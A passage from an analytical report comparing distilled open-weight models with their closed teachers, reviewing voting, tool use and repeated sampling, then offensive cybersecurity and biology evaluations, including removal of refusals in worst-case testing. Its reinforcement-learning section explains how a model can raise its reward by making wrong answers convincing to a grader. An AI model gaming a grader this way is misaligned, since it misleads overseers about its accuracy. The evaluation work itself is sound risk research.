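Self-consistency, which samples many answers and picks the most common one, can be used when there is no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it on the idea that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the score of PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school maths problems.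 The much smaller UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Gains were generally larger for larger models, so voting tended to widen the gap between strong and weak ones.

The 100 tasks help explain why. The teacher gives the right answer 60% of the time on its 70 tasks, so no wrong answer can be more common than the right one, and a vote over enough samples scores 70%. The student gives the right answer only 20% of the time on its 50 tasks. If its mistakes are all different, the right answer still wins the vote, and the student's score approaches 50%. But if one wrong answer makes up 30% of its samples on a task, that answer wins instead. To beat the teacher's single-attempt score of 42%, the student's most common answer has to be right on at least 43 of its 50 tasks. Most of R1's students beat its single-attempt score by voting, but none beat the score R1 reached by voting.

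Voting also stops helping much sooner than sampling with a verifier does. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per maths problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they chose the final answer by voting or with a model trained to rate answers, the score rose by at most about one point, from 40.5% to 41.4%. After about a hundred samples, the most common answer is usually clear, and further samples don't change the result.

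*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) found that when most samples were correct, voting picked a correct answer more than 99% of the time, and a trained verifier added almost nothing. Voting didn't work when correct samples were the minority, and the verifier was most useful there. On a number puzzle called Countdown, the verifier cut the overall share of wrong selections from 24.7% to 3.1%.

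Voting can even make a model less accurate. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models judged whether solutions to maths problems were valid after researchers had altered them. On one of the questions, voting reduced GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 76.3% to 32.0%. The paper attributes the drop to voting reinforcing a mistake the model makes consistently. Voting worked better for another open model, Qwen3-14B, after fine-tuning on the task, which anyone with the weights can do.

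In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), voting outperformed several more complicated methods, including repeated revision, on maths and science tests. Combining votes with a verifier is more promising. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) trained models to score solutions as well as write them, then weighted each vote by the solution's score. This beat plain voting with eight or more samples, and the trend also held for the 1.5B student that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

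Extra verifiers may also help weak models more than strong ones, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite for plain voting. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) used several models to check each answer and reported gains of up to 20% for small models and 10% for large ones. The verifiers could be weaker than the model they checked. A student's owner could therefore narrow the gap with the teacher by adding open verifiers, unless the teacher's users add them too.

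None of this helps much with long, varied answers such as laboratory plans, because someone first has to decide which plans agree.

### Search and code execution

Search gives a model facts it doesn't remember, and code execution lets it calculate exactly and test its own work. Both address weaknesses that students tend to have. For example, RL did little for students' scores on tests of knowledge, but search might supply some of the missing facts.

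Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, give some idea of how much tools can make up for. They tested models on BOTS v1, a set of questions about recorded attacks on a company's network, in which the model works as a defender. All scores below are shares of the available points, and the models had information from earlier questions with and without tools:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
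|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.9% | 88.4% |

Tools reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 55 points to less than six. The questions have been public for years, so the gap without tools may partly reflect some models having memorised answers. Tools closed most of the gap whatever its cause, so a student that has memorised less than its teacher could gain in the same way.

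The student would still need to use the tools well. On the same questions, the open model DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 tool calls and scored 73.0%, while Opus 4.8 made 603 and scored 93.9%. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra calls often come after a model has missed the important evidence. A search engine can't make up for this, because the model still has to search for the right things and identify the evidence in the results.

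Small open models have caught up with older closed ones on simpler tool use. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared Gemma 4 26B with GPT-5 on 30 tasks and found that both completed about 60%, with a difference of 0.4 percentage points. GPT-5 was then nine months old, so this doesn't show that a small model can use tools as well as a current closed one.

Code execution can also supply part of the missing verifier. In *T1* (2025), small models use tools to check their own answers. *T1* proves, for a simplified case, that the best of several samples is more likely to be correct when the check rejects more wrong answers. Tools can check calculations and programs this way, but neither code nor a search engine can show whether a laboratory procedure would work unless someone has already tried it and published the result.

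### One long attempt or several short ones

A model can also use its tokens on one long attempt in which it revises its work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six Claude and GPT models from three generations. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, scores barely rose beyond the first 16,000 tokens.

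*More compute, more capability*, by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones. The newer models usually did better with large budgets because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. If a student resembles an older model more than its teacher does, giving both the same large computing budget will widen the gap between them. But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers tested only closed models.

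They also found that models choose better among their own answers with outside help. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. The second figure is generous because it includes any correct answer the model submitted, even if the model later replaced it. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A stronger teacher may be better than its student at choosing among its answers, but it is still far from perfect.

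The advantage of continuing one attempt also fades. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four systems up to 100 million tokens per task on 14 open-ended problems with automatic scoring. One system used the open model Kimi K2.7, and the other three used closed models. The researchers compared the gain from continuing an attempt with the gain from starting afresh and keeping the best result.

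They measured both with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one side makes $n$ independent attempts and the other makes $m$, and all are equally promising, the best result is equally likely to be any of the $n+m$. The first side therefore wins with odds of $n$ to $m$, which corresponds to a rating difference of

$$400\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

Making ten times as many fresh attempts therefore adds 400 points. Several systems initially gained faster than this by continuing an existing attempt, but at the largest budgets all four were gaining more slowly. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones. At very large budgets, then, results depend less on a model's skill at long attempts and more on how many attempts its user can run.

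### Advantages of an open student

Someone with an open model and enough hardware can make as many attempts as they like, while providers limit how much customers can use a closed one. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a team that uses models to write machine-checked proofs. The team paid for six subscriptions at \$200 a month and still faced usage limits. A single 13-hour run through an API cost about \$1,300, a rate of roughly \$70,000 a month. The team is now trying open models that it runs itself.

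An open student that refuses nothing also has an advantage over the served teacher. In the 100-task example, if the served teacher consistently refuses 26 of the 70 tasks it could solve, it scores 44.0% with ten attempts, just below the student's 44.6%. More attempts don't help the teacher if it refuses every time. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its attempts at offensive security challenges.

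The owner of an open model can also train it on its successful attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) calls repeated sampling the backbone of RL with verified rewards. In the example, ten attempts give the owner correct solutions to about 45 tasks. If training on them raised the student's success rate from 0.2 to 0.9 on all 50 tasks it can solve, it would score 45% in one attempt, ahead of the teacher's 42%. The gain may be smaller on new tasks, since Kim and colleagues found that training a model on its own filtered answers helped much less on new questions than on its training questions. The developer of a closed model can train it the same way, but a customer can't without the developer's cooperation.

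### Token budgets and money budgets

If two models get equal money rather than equal tokens, the cheaper one can make more attempts, sometimes many more. A full run of *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in construction finance, uses about 10 million tokens. That cost between \$0.78 and \$2.98 with open models and would have cost about \$57, or 19 to 73 times as much, at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8.

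Suppose that each attempt in the 100-task example uses 100,000 tokens, and costs \$1 with the teacher and 5 cents with the student (again invented numbers). The number of attempts is in brackets:

| Budget per task | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 10.0% (1) | 42.0% (1) |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 44.6% (10) | 70.0% (10) |
| \$0.50 | 44.6% (10) | 0% (0) |
| \$1 | 49.4% (20) | 42.0% (1) |
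| \$2 | 50.0% (40) | 58.8% (2) |

With equal token budgets, the teacher wins whenever the budget covers at least one attempt. With equal money, the student wins until the budget reaches \$2, which is enough for a second attempt by the teacher. From then on the teacher stays ahead, because spending more doesn't widen the range of problems the student can solve.

The same reversal has occurred at real prices. In Brown and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the problems for \$10.80 in total. One attempt per problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for \$51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for \$39. Both closed models would have beaten DeepSeek's model if it had also been limited to one attempt. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that, on a set of hard science questions, open models mostly offered the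 best value at low and medium cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates.

An open model can fail because of a token limit rather than a lack of ability. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent running on local hardware passed only one of 48 runs under a tight limit because it used up its tokens before writing anything. Limits on the number of messages have a similar effect. According to *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), the two best open models, once they had enough turns to finish, matched or beat the two strongest closed models tested on a cybersecurity benchmark.

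A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per solved task. On two proof-writing jobs in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed 3 hours 50 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol needed about 1 hour 32 minutes and fewer input tokens. If a model keeps trying until it succeeds, the average cost per solved task is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. In the example, that is 25 cents for the student and \$1.67 for the teacher, but only on tasks both can solve, and any money spent on a task the student can't solve is wasted.

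The saving also depends on hardware and model size. In *AgentFloor*, Gemma 4 26B cost about a fifteenth as much as GPT-5 per completed task when it ran on a desktop computer, but about a third as much on a rented data-centre chip. A student the size of Kimi K3 needs far more hardware, so the open models closest to the frontier may lack much of the price advantage that small students have.

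## What the cybersecurity evidence shows

Cybersecurity is the hazardous domain where a student model is most likely to exceed its teacher, because automatic checks make filtering, RL and repeated sampling easier there than in biology or chemistry.

Most of the public evidence concerns two Chinese developers. Z.AI released GLM-5.1 in the spring of 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Critics accuse both companies of distilling American models, but nobody outside the companies knows which teacher was used for which model.

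### Lebovic's test of GLM 5.1

GLM 5.1 outscored its alleged teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, on Lebovic's April 2026 test. The test has ten penetration-testing scenarios, in which a model has to find a way into a system without human help. Lebovic's team had found all the vulnerabilities itself, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. He scored the models at 5 million and 25 million tokens per scenario.

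Qwen 3.6 Plus, another alleged student of Opus 4.6, also regularly beat Opus 4.6, and a Qwen model small enough to run on a laptop when compressed beat it in some scenarios. The previous generation's large Qwen 3.5 model had done badly despite good scores on public benchmarks, which suggests that tuning a model for public benchmarks isn't enough to do well on this test.

Ten scenarios are very few, though. If two models were equally good and there were no ties, one of them would still win at least seven scenarios 34% of the time. The scores also seem to include partial progress, since only a perfect score means the model found and exploited the vulnerability. A model could therefore have a higher average score by making partial progress more often.

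Refusals could also have lowered Opus 4.6's score, and Lebovic doesn't mention them when he reports the result. Refusals alone can determine the outcome of such a comparison. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of ten models on security tasks that could serve attackers or defenders, five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or build an exploit. The three open models, which included GLM-5.3, refused at most ten such requests. But Opus 4.8 was not among the five, so the older Opus 4.6 probably didn't refuse everything either.

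*DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) combined the results of two open models. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored lower than GLM 5.1 but approached the scenarios differently. When Lebovic took the better of their two scores in each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7, which beats GLM 5.1 alone. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* similarly found that different models performed best at different stages of a defensive security task.

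The pair of open models had up to 50 million tokens per scenario, while Opus 4.7 had 25 million and only one attempt, so the result doesn't show open models exceeding a closed one on an equal token budget. The result is more impressive on cost, because a full run of the test cost \$3.57 with DeepSeek v4 Pro and \$129.24 with Opus 4.7.

### How far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023, and closed models have consistently been the most capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the gap between closed models and two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

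The researchers first gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest would suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

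The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been at the frontier.

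AISI concludes from these results that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks closed models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in the spring, were well above that trend, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will make a similar jump.

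Trailing the frontier doesn't settle how GLM-5.2 compares with its own teacher. It was level with Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, so if Opus 4.6 was its main teacher, it had caught up in that respect. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a suggestion by researchers at Graphistry that Z.AI distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. They haven't proved this, but if they are right, it was well below both teachers in tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These are scores out of 100 from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

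| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets with each. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models but left their trained refusals in place. This is close to testing the unrestricted teacher, though any refusals would have lowered the closed models' scores.

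AISI and CAISI both put GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.6, which makes it harder to believe that GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM 5.1, was generally ahead of Opus 4.6. Lebovic may have found a real lead specific to his kind of scenario. Axios reports that Graphistry and Semgrep, in their own tests, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. CAISI found the largest relative gap in developing exploits, which is a different skill.

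AISI made no special effort to find the best setup for the open models, so it thinks its results probably understate their ability slightly. The token limit is less of a problem, at least for the short tasks. When AISI raised it twentyfold, to 50 million tokens per task, and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

Limits can distort other tests much more. On the benchmark in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, a model that runs out of messages scores zero, even on the parts it has already completed. The best open models did well on this benchmark once they had enough turns. It covers defensive work, so those results don't contradict AISI's results on attacks.

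AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost \$15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost \$6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were \$12.50 and \$0.28. A full run on the simulated network cost about \$85 with either Opus model, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

About 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost as much as one with Opus 4.5, but the extra runs help very little if V4-Pro always gets stuck in the same place.

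### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its launch. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
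|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks on which the model reached the top level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

UK AISI and CAISI again disabled the filters on the closed models, and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. The assessment is preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the agencies ran only a few tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. But the gap is much too large for small changes in setup to explain. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, for example, differed by only three points between this assessment and CAISI's earlier report.

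K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs. The two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. GPT-5.5 had completed it in only three in the spring, according to Help Net Security. With so few runs, two equally good models could easily get one success and three. If each had a 20% chance of success per run, it would succeed at most once in ten runs about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time.

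If K3's true success rate is 10%, its owner would need nine runs for a 61% chance of at least one success, which is about the best closed models' success rate in a single run. In the simulation, failed runs cost only money, because the network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real attack, the first failure could warn the target.

K3 scored below its teacher on ExploitBench, whichever Claude model that was. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* lists 78.0% for Claude Fable 5, the teacher that Kratsios named, and 40.0% for Opus 4.8, the candidate that would be easier for K3 to exceed. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, K3 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 (80.0% against 78.1%). So K3 may have exceeded Opus 4.8 at reproducing known vulnerabilities while remaining below it at the more dangerous skill that ExploitBench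 tests.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the pattern. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but little exploit development. K3's scores fit this explanation well, since it came close to Fable 5 on DeepSWE, a harmless coding benchmark (67.5% against 69.7%), but fell far behind it on ExploitBench.

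At least for GLM-5.2, missing attack data can't be the whole explanation for the gap. The model trailed Opus 4.8 by 17 points on ExploitBench, but also by 19 points on PortBench, where models only convert programs from one language to another and a safety filter has nothing to block. The American companies may also have trained their models more on security work, which would produce the same gap without any distillation.

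The token limit is a more serious objection here than for GLM-5.2, because K3 seems to benefit more than other models from a higher limit. In Z.AI's runs of ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit tasks, K3 solved 36 with a two-hour limit and 70 with a six-hour limit. *GLM-5.3* lists smaller relative gains for Fable 5 (181 to 247) and GPT-5.6 Sol (216 to 293). But even with six hours, K3 solved fewer than half as many tasks as either of them solved in two.

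A faster model can also write more within those time limits. Z.AI assumed speeds of 40 tokens per second for K3 and 115 for GLM-5.3, so K3 in six hours and GLM-5.3 in two could each write somewhat over 800,000 tokens. With those limits, K3 solved 70 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 105. The short limit therefore explains a good part of K3's low score, but GLM-5.3 still solved more tasks when both models could write about the same amount.

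### GLM-5.3 and later results

GLM-5.3 is the strongest evidence so far that further training can take an open model past an alleged teacher in offensive cybersecurity. Z.AI used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and attributes every improvement to post-training, meaning the training that follows a model's initial pretraining. These are the scores on its *GLM-5.3* card:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
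|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

If Graphistry is right about GLM-5.2's teachers, Z.AI started with a student well below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and took it well above both within two months. With their filters off, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 in CAISI's tests. This improvement is what one would expect if RL with a verifier lets a student improve beyond the limit set by imitating its teachers.

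One reason for caution is that Z.AI ran the GLM-5.3 tests itself, although its figures for GLM-5.2 and K3 match those of the two governments. Another is that post-training can include more distillation, perhaps from newer teachers. If Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those teachers, GLM-5.3 still scored more than 20 points below it on ExploitBench.

Reports differ on whether Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it was not a dedicated cybersecurity model and that its cyber skills emerged from broader RL on software tasks. If KrASIA's account is right, a model may gain offensive skills without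 its developer aiming for them, and a teacher's refusals would be even less of an obstacle.

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little. It leads Fable 5 by 0.7 points on 1,507 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The benchmark is also easier than finding new vulnerabilities. As noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains, a model has to trigger a bug that others have already found, and it is given varying amounts of information about that bug.

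ExploitBench goes further, but its score isn't a clean measure of how well a model can exploit a given vulnerability. According to noze, between 36% and 83% of the credit, depending on the model, came from using the vulnerability that the task intended, and the rest came from other bugs. A model that finds another route has still shown a relevant skill.

The Anthropic column may also be mislabeled. Z.AI's card lists Fable 5, whereas KrASIA attributes the same scores to Mythos 5. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Fable 5 refused every offensive challenge, so the version customers get could hardly have scored 78.0%. The score probably comes from a less restricted Claude, which would make the comparison more useful for judging whether a student has surpassed the underlying model.

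GLM-5.3's 54.4% is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models behind the jump in April. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, so on this benchmark the lag was again about four months. Anyone can now download the model. Axios reports that Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, but acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify the model after release.

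Closed models continued to improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger protection than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. With their safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It had achieved the best result on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

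Those results don't include any open models. GLM-5.3 was behind GPT-5.6 Sol on both exploit benchmarks, so it would probably have failed too. The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. Help Net Security reports that the test had no human defenders, and that a network setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

### Short tasks and long attacks

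GLM-5.2 trailed the closed frontier by four months on AISI's short tasks and by almost seven on the simulated network. Irregular, which tests AI models on offensive security, found a similar difference. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), GLM-5.2 shows technical depth comparable to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on self-contained tasks. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in the CyScenarioBench suite, where those three models did better. It often completed an early stage but then failed to finish the attack.

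Distillation could cause this, because a student's errors compound over a long task and a closed teacher hides the reasoning it uses to plan one. If so, a student would copy individual techniques more easily than the ability to keep a plan going for hours.

However, closed models have shown the same weakness. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex performed well on separate security skills but completed no CyScenarioBench scenario. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on that suite at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. Models seem to learn the separate skills first, so an open model a few months behind would show this pattern even without distillation.

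A small difference in reliability also becomes a large one over many steps. If a model gets past each step with probability $r$, it completes a 32-step attack with probability

$$r^{32}$$

With a per-step success rate of $r = 0.987$, the chance of completing every step is about 66%, roughly the success rate of the best closed models on The Last Ones. With $r = 0.931$, it is about 10%, which was K3's rate. On a single-step task, the two models would score 98.7% and 93.1% and look nearly equal.

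This is only a rough picture, because real steps differ in difficulty. A model with K3's completion rate and the same chance of failure at every step would reach step 12 on average, but K3 reached step 17, so its failures must have come later in the attack than the formula implies. GLM-5.2's tendency to stall at step 11 also suggests a particular obstacle. AISI says it can't tell from its data whether a model stalls because it lacks the security skill for that step or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them.

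Size might matter as well. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about 750 billion for GLM-5.2, and was the first open model to solve a CyScenarioBench scenario in Irregular's tests. Irregular found that K3 kept track of an attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2. K3 solved nothing in the hardest suite, which involves open-ended research on real targets, and Irregular attributes the remaining gap mainly to reliability over long tasks rather than a lack of security knowledge. K3 is allegedly a distilled model, so its progress counts against the idea that distilled models can't learn long tasks.

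GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 without getting bigger. KrASIA reports that Z.AI trained it on tasks meant to resemble several days of work by a senior engineer. Its DeepSWE score rose from 46.2% to 66.9%, and it solved 105 tasks on ExploitGym's two-hour test, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Too little training on long tasks therefore explains GLM-5.2's weakness better than its size does, and has more evidence behind it than any limit on what distillation can transfer. The weakness hasn't gone away. Z.AI acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying vulnerabilities than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

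## What the biology and chemistry evidence shows

GLM-5.3 became much better at exploiting software after training on tasks that a machine could score. Far fewer such tasks exist in biology and chemistry, so a distilled model has fewer ways to surpass its teacher in those fields. Much less public evidence is available too, and little of it concerns chemistry.

### Why the ways past a teacher are narrower

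RL requires rewards for many thousands of attempts, and no laboratory could test that many quickly or cheaply. A program can check answers in some computational parts of biology and chemistry, but these parts don't include the physical work. For most of the rest, developers have to reward written answers, and a model can score better on those without becoming more useful in practice.

When the answers are open-ended, the grader is usually another model. Suppose the student is right with probability $p$, and the grader accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. The student's average reward is then

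$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

A perfect verifier accepts every right answer ($a = 1$) and no wrong ones ($b = 0$), so the student can raise its reward only by being right more often. With an imperfect grader, it can also raise its reward by making its wrong answers more convincing. For example, if the student is right 30% of the time ($p = 0.3$) and the grader accepts 90% of right answers ($a = 0.9$) and 20% of wrong ones ($b = 0.2$), the average reward is 0.41 (these values are invented). If the student learns to write wrong answers that the grader accepts half the time, its reward rises to 0.62 with no gain in accuracy. If the grader still accepted only 20% of wrong answers, the student would have to double its accuracy to 60% to get the same reward.

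A grader that accepts wrong answers also makes it less useful to filter the teacher's answers or pick the best of many attempts.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) reports what is probably the most thorough public test of how far extra training can take an open model in biology. OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before its release. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then applied more reinforcement learning in each domain, with web browsing for biology and a coding environment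 for cybersecurity.

The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that o3 could also browse the web. This comes close to the strict comparison with an unrestricted closed model. If anything, the setup favoured gpt-oss, which had extra biology training that o3 lacked.

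The table shows how the trained model did on OpenAI's four biology tests. The expert score is the level that about one in five experts exceeds, except in the first row, where OpenAI gives only an approximate figure for experts.

| Test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss and experts | Trained gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below |
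| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up (multiple choice) | 63% | above | 1 point above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below | below |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | below | below |

The model beat experts on questions that tested knowledge but did worse than them at working out why an experiment had failed, which is closer to what someone in a laboratory needs. Its one-point lead over o3 isn't reliable, because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in the model card for the release version, o3 has the highest score on that test too.

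SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more automated tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. But SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual probing by its staff, placed the trained model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", in the model card's words. A distilled model could likewise match its teacher on short written tests and still be a worse assistant.

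Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused every question, so its rise above the expert score came largely from answering the questions instead of refusing. Voting over many answers to the practical-knowledge questions didn't help. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning. This fits the results from other fields, where RL added little on tests of knowledge.

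A lack of biology data in pretraining is a less likely explanation. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way.

### Whether gpt-oss was a student

The biology result is evidence about what RL and tools can add to an open model, but only indirect evidence about distilled models, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed that gpt-oss learned from o3's answers. If gpt-oss had learned from them, the result would be a rare test of a distilled open model with both RL and tools. The model card describes RL techniques similar to those used for o3, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) also mentions a supervised fine-tuning stage, without identifying the source of the examples. *Where Do Reasoning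 Models Refuse?* (2025) classes the smaller gpt-oss-20b as trained directly by RL, in contrast to three distilled models.

Direct evidence about distillation in biology and chemistry is scarce. In a chemistry study from January 2026, researchers fine-tuned open models on a safeguarded frontier model's answers and closed about 40% of the gap between the open models and an unrestricted frontier model.

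The cybersecurity half of OpenAI's study does include a small distillation experiment. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3, but gpt-oss's score did not really improve. They had better access to the teacher than any outsider would. However, gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so it may have had little left to learn from those examples.

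RL on 264 security puzzles didn't help much either. On the hardest puzzles, with 12 attempts at each, the trained model scored 3 points below o3, according to the model card. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Removing refusals and adding browsing had helped most in biology but added almost nothing here, because gpt-oss hadn't refused any of the security tests to begin with and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early.

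To estimate what more attempts would achieve, Wallace and colleagues adjusted the usual formula to allow for attempts that tend to fail together:

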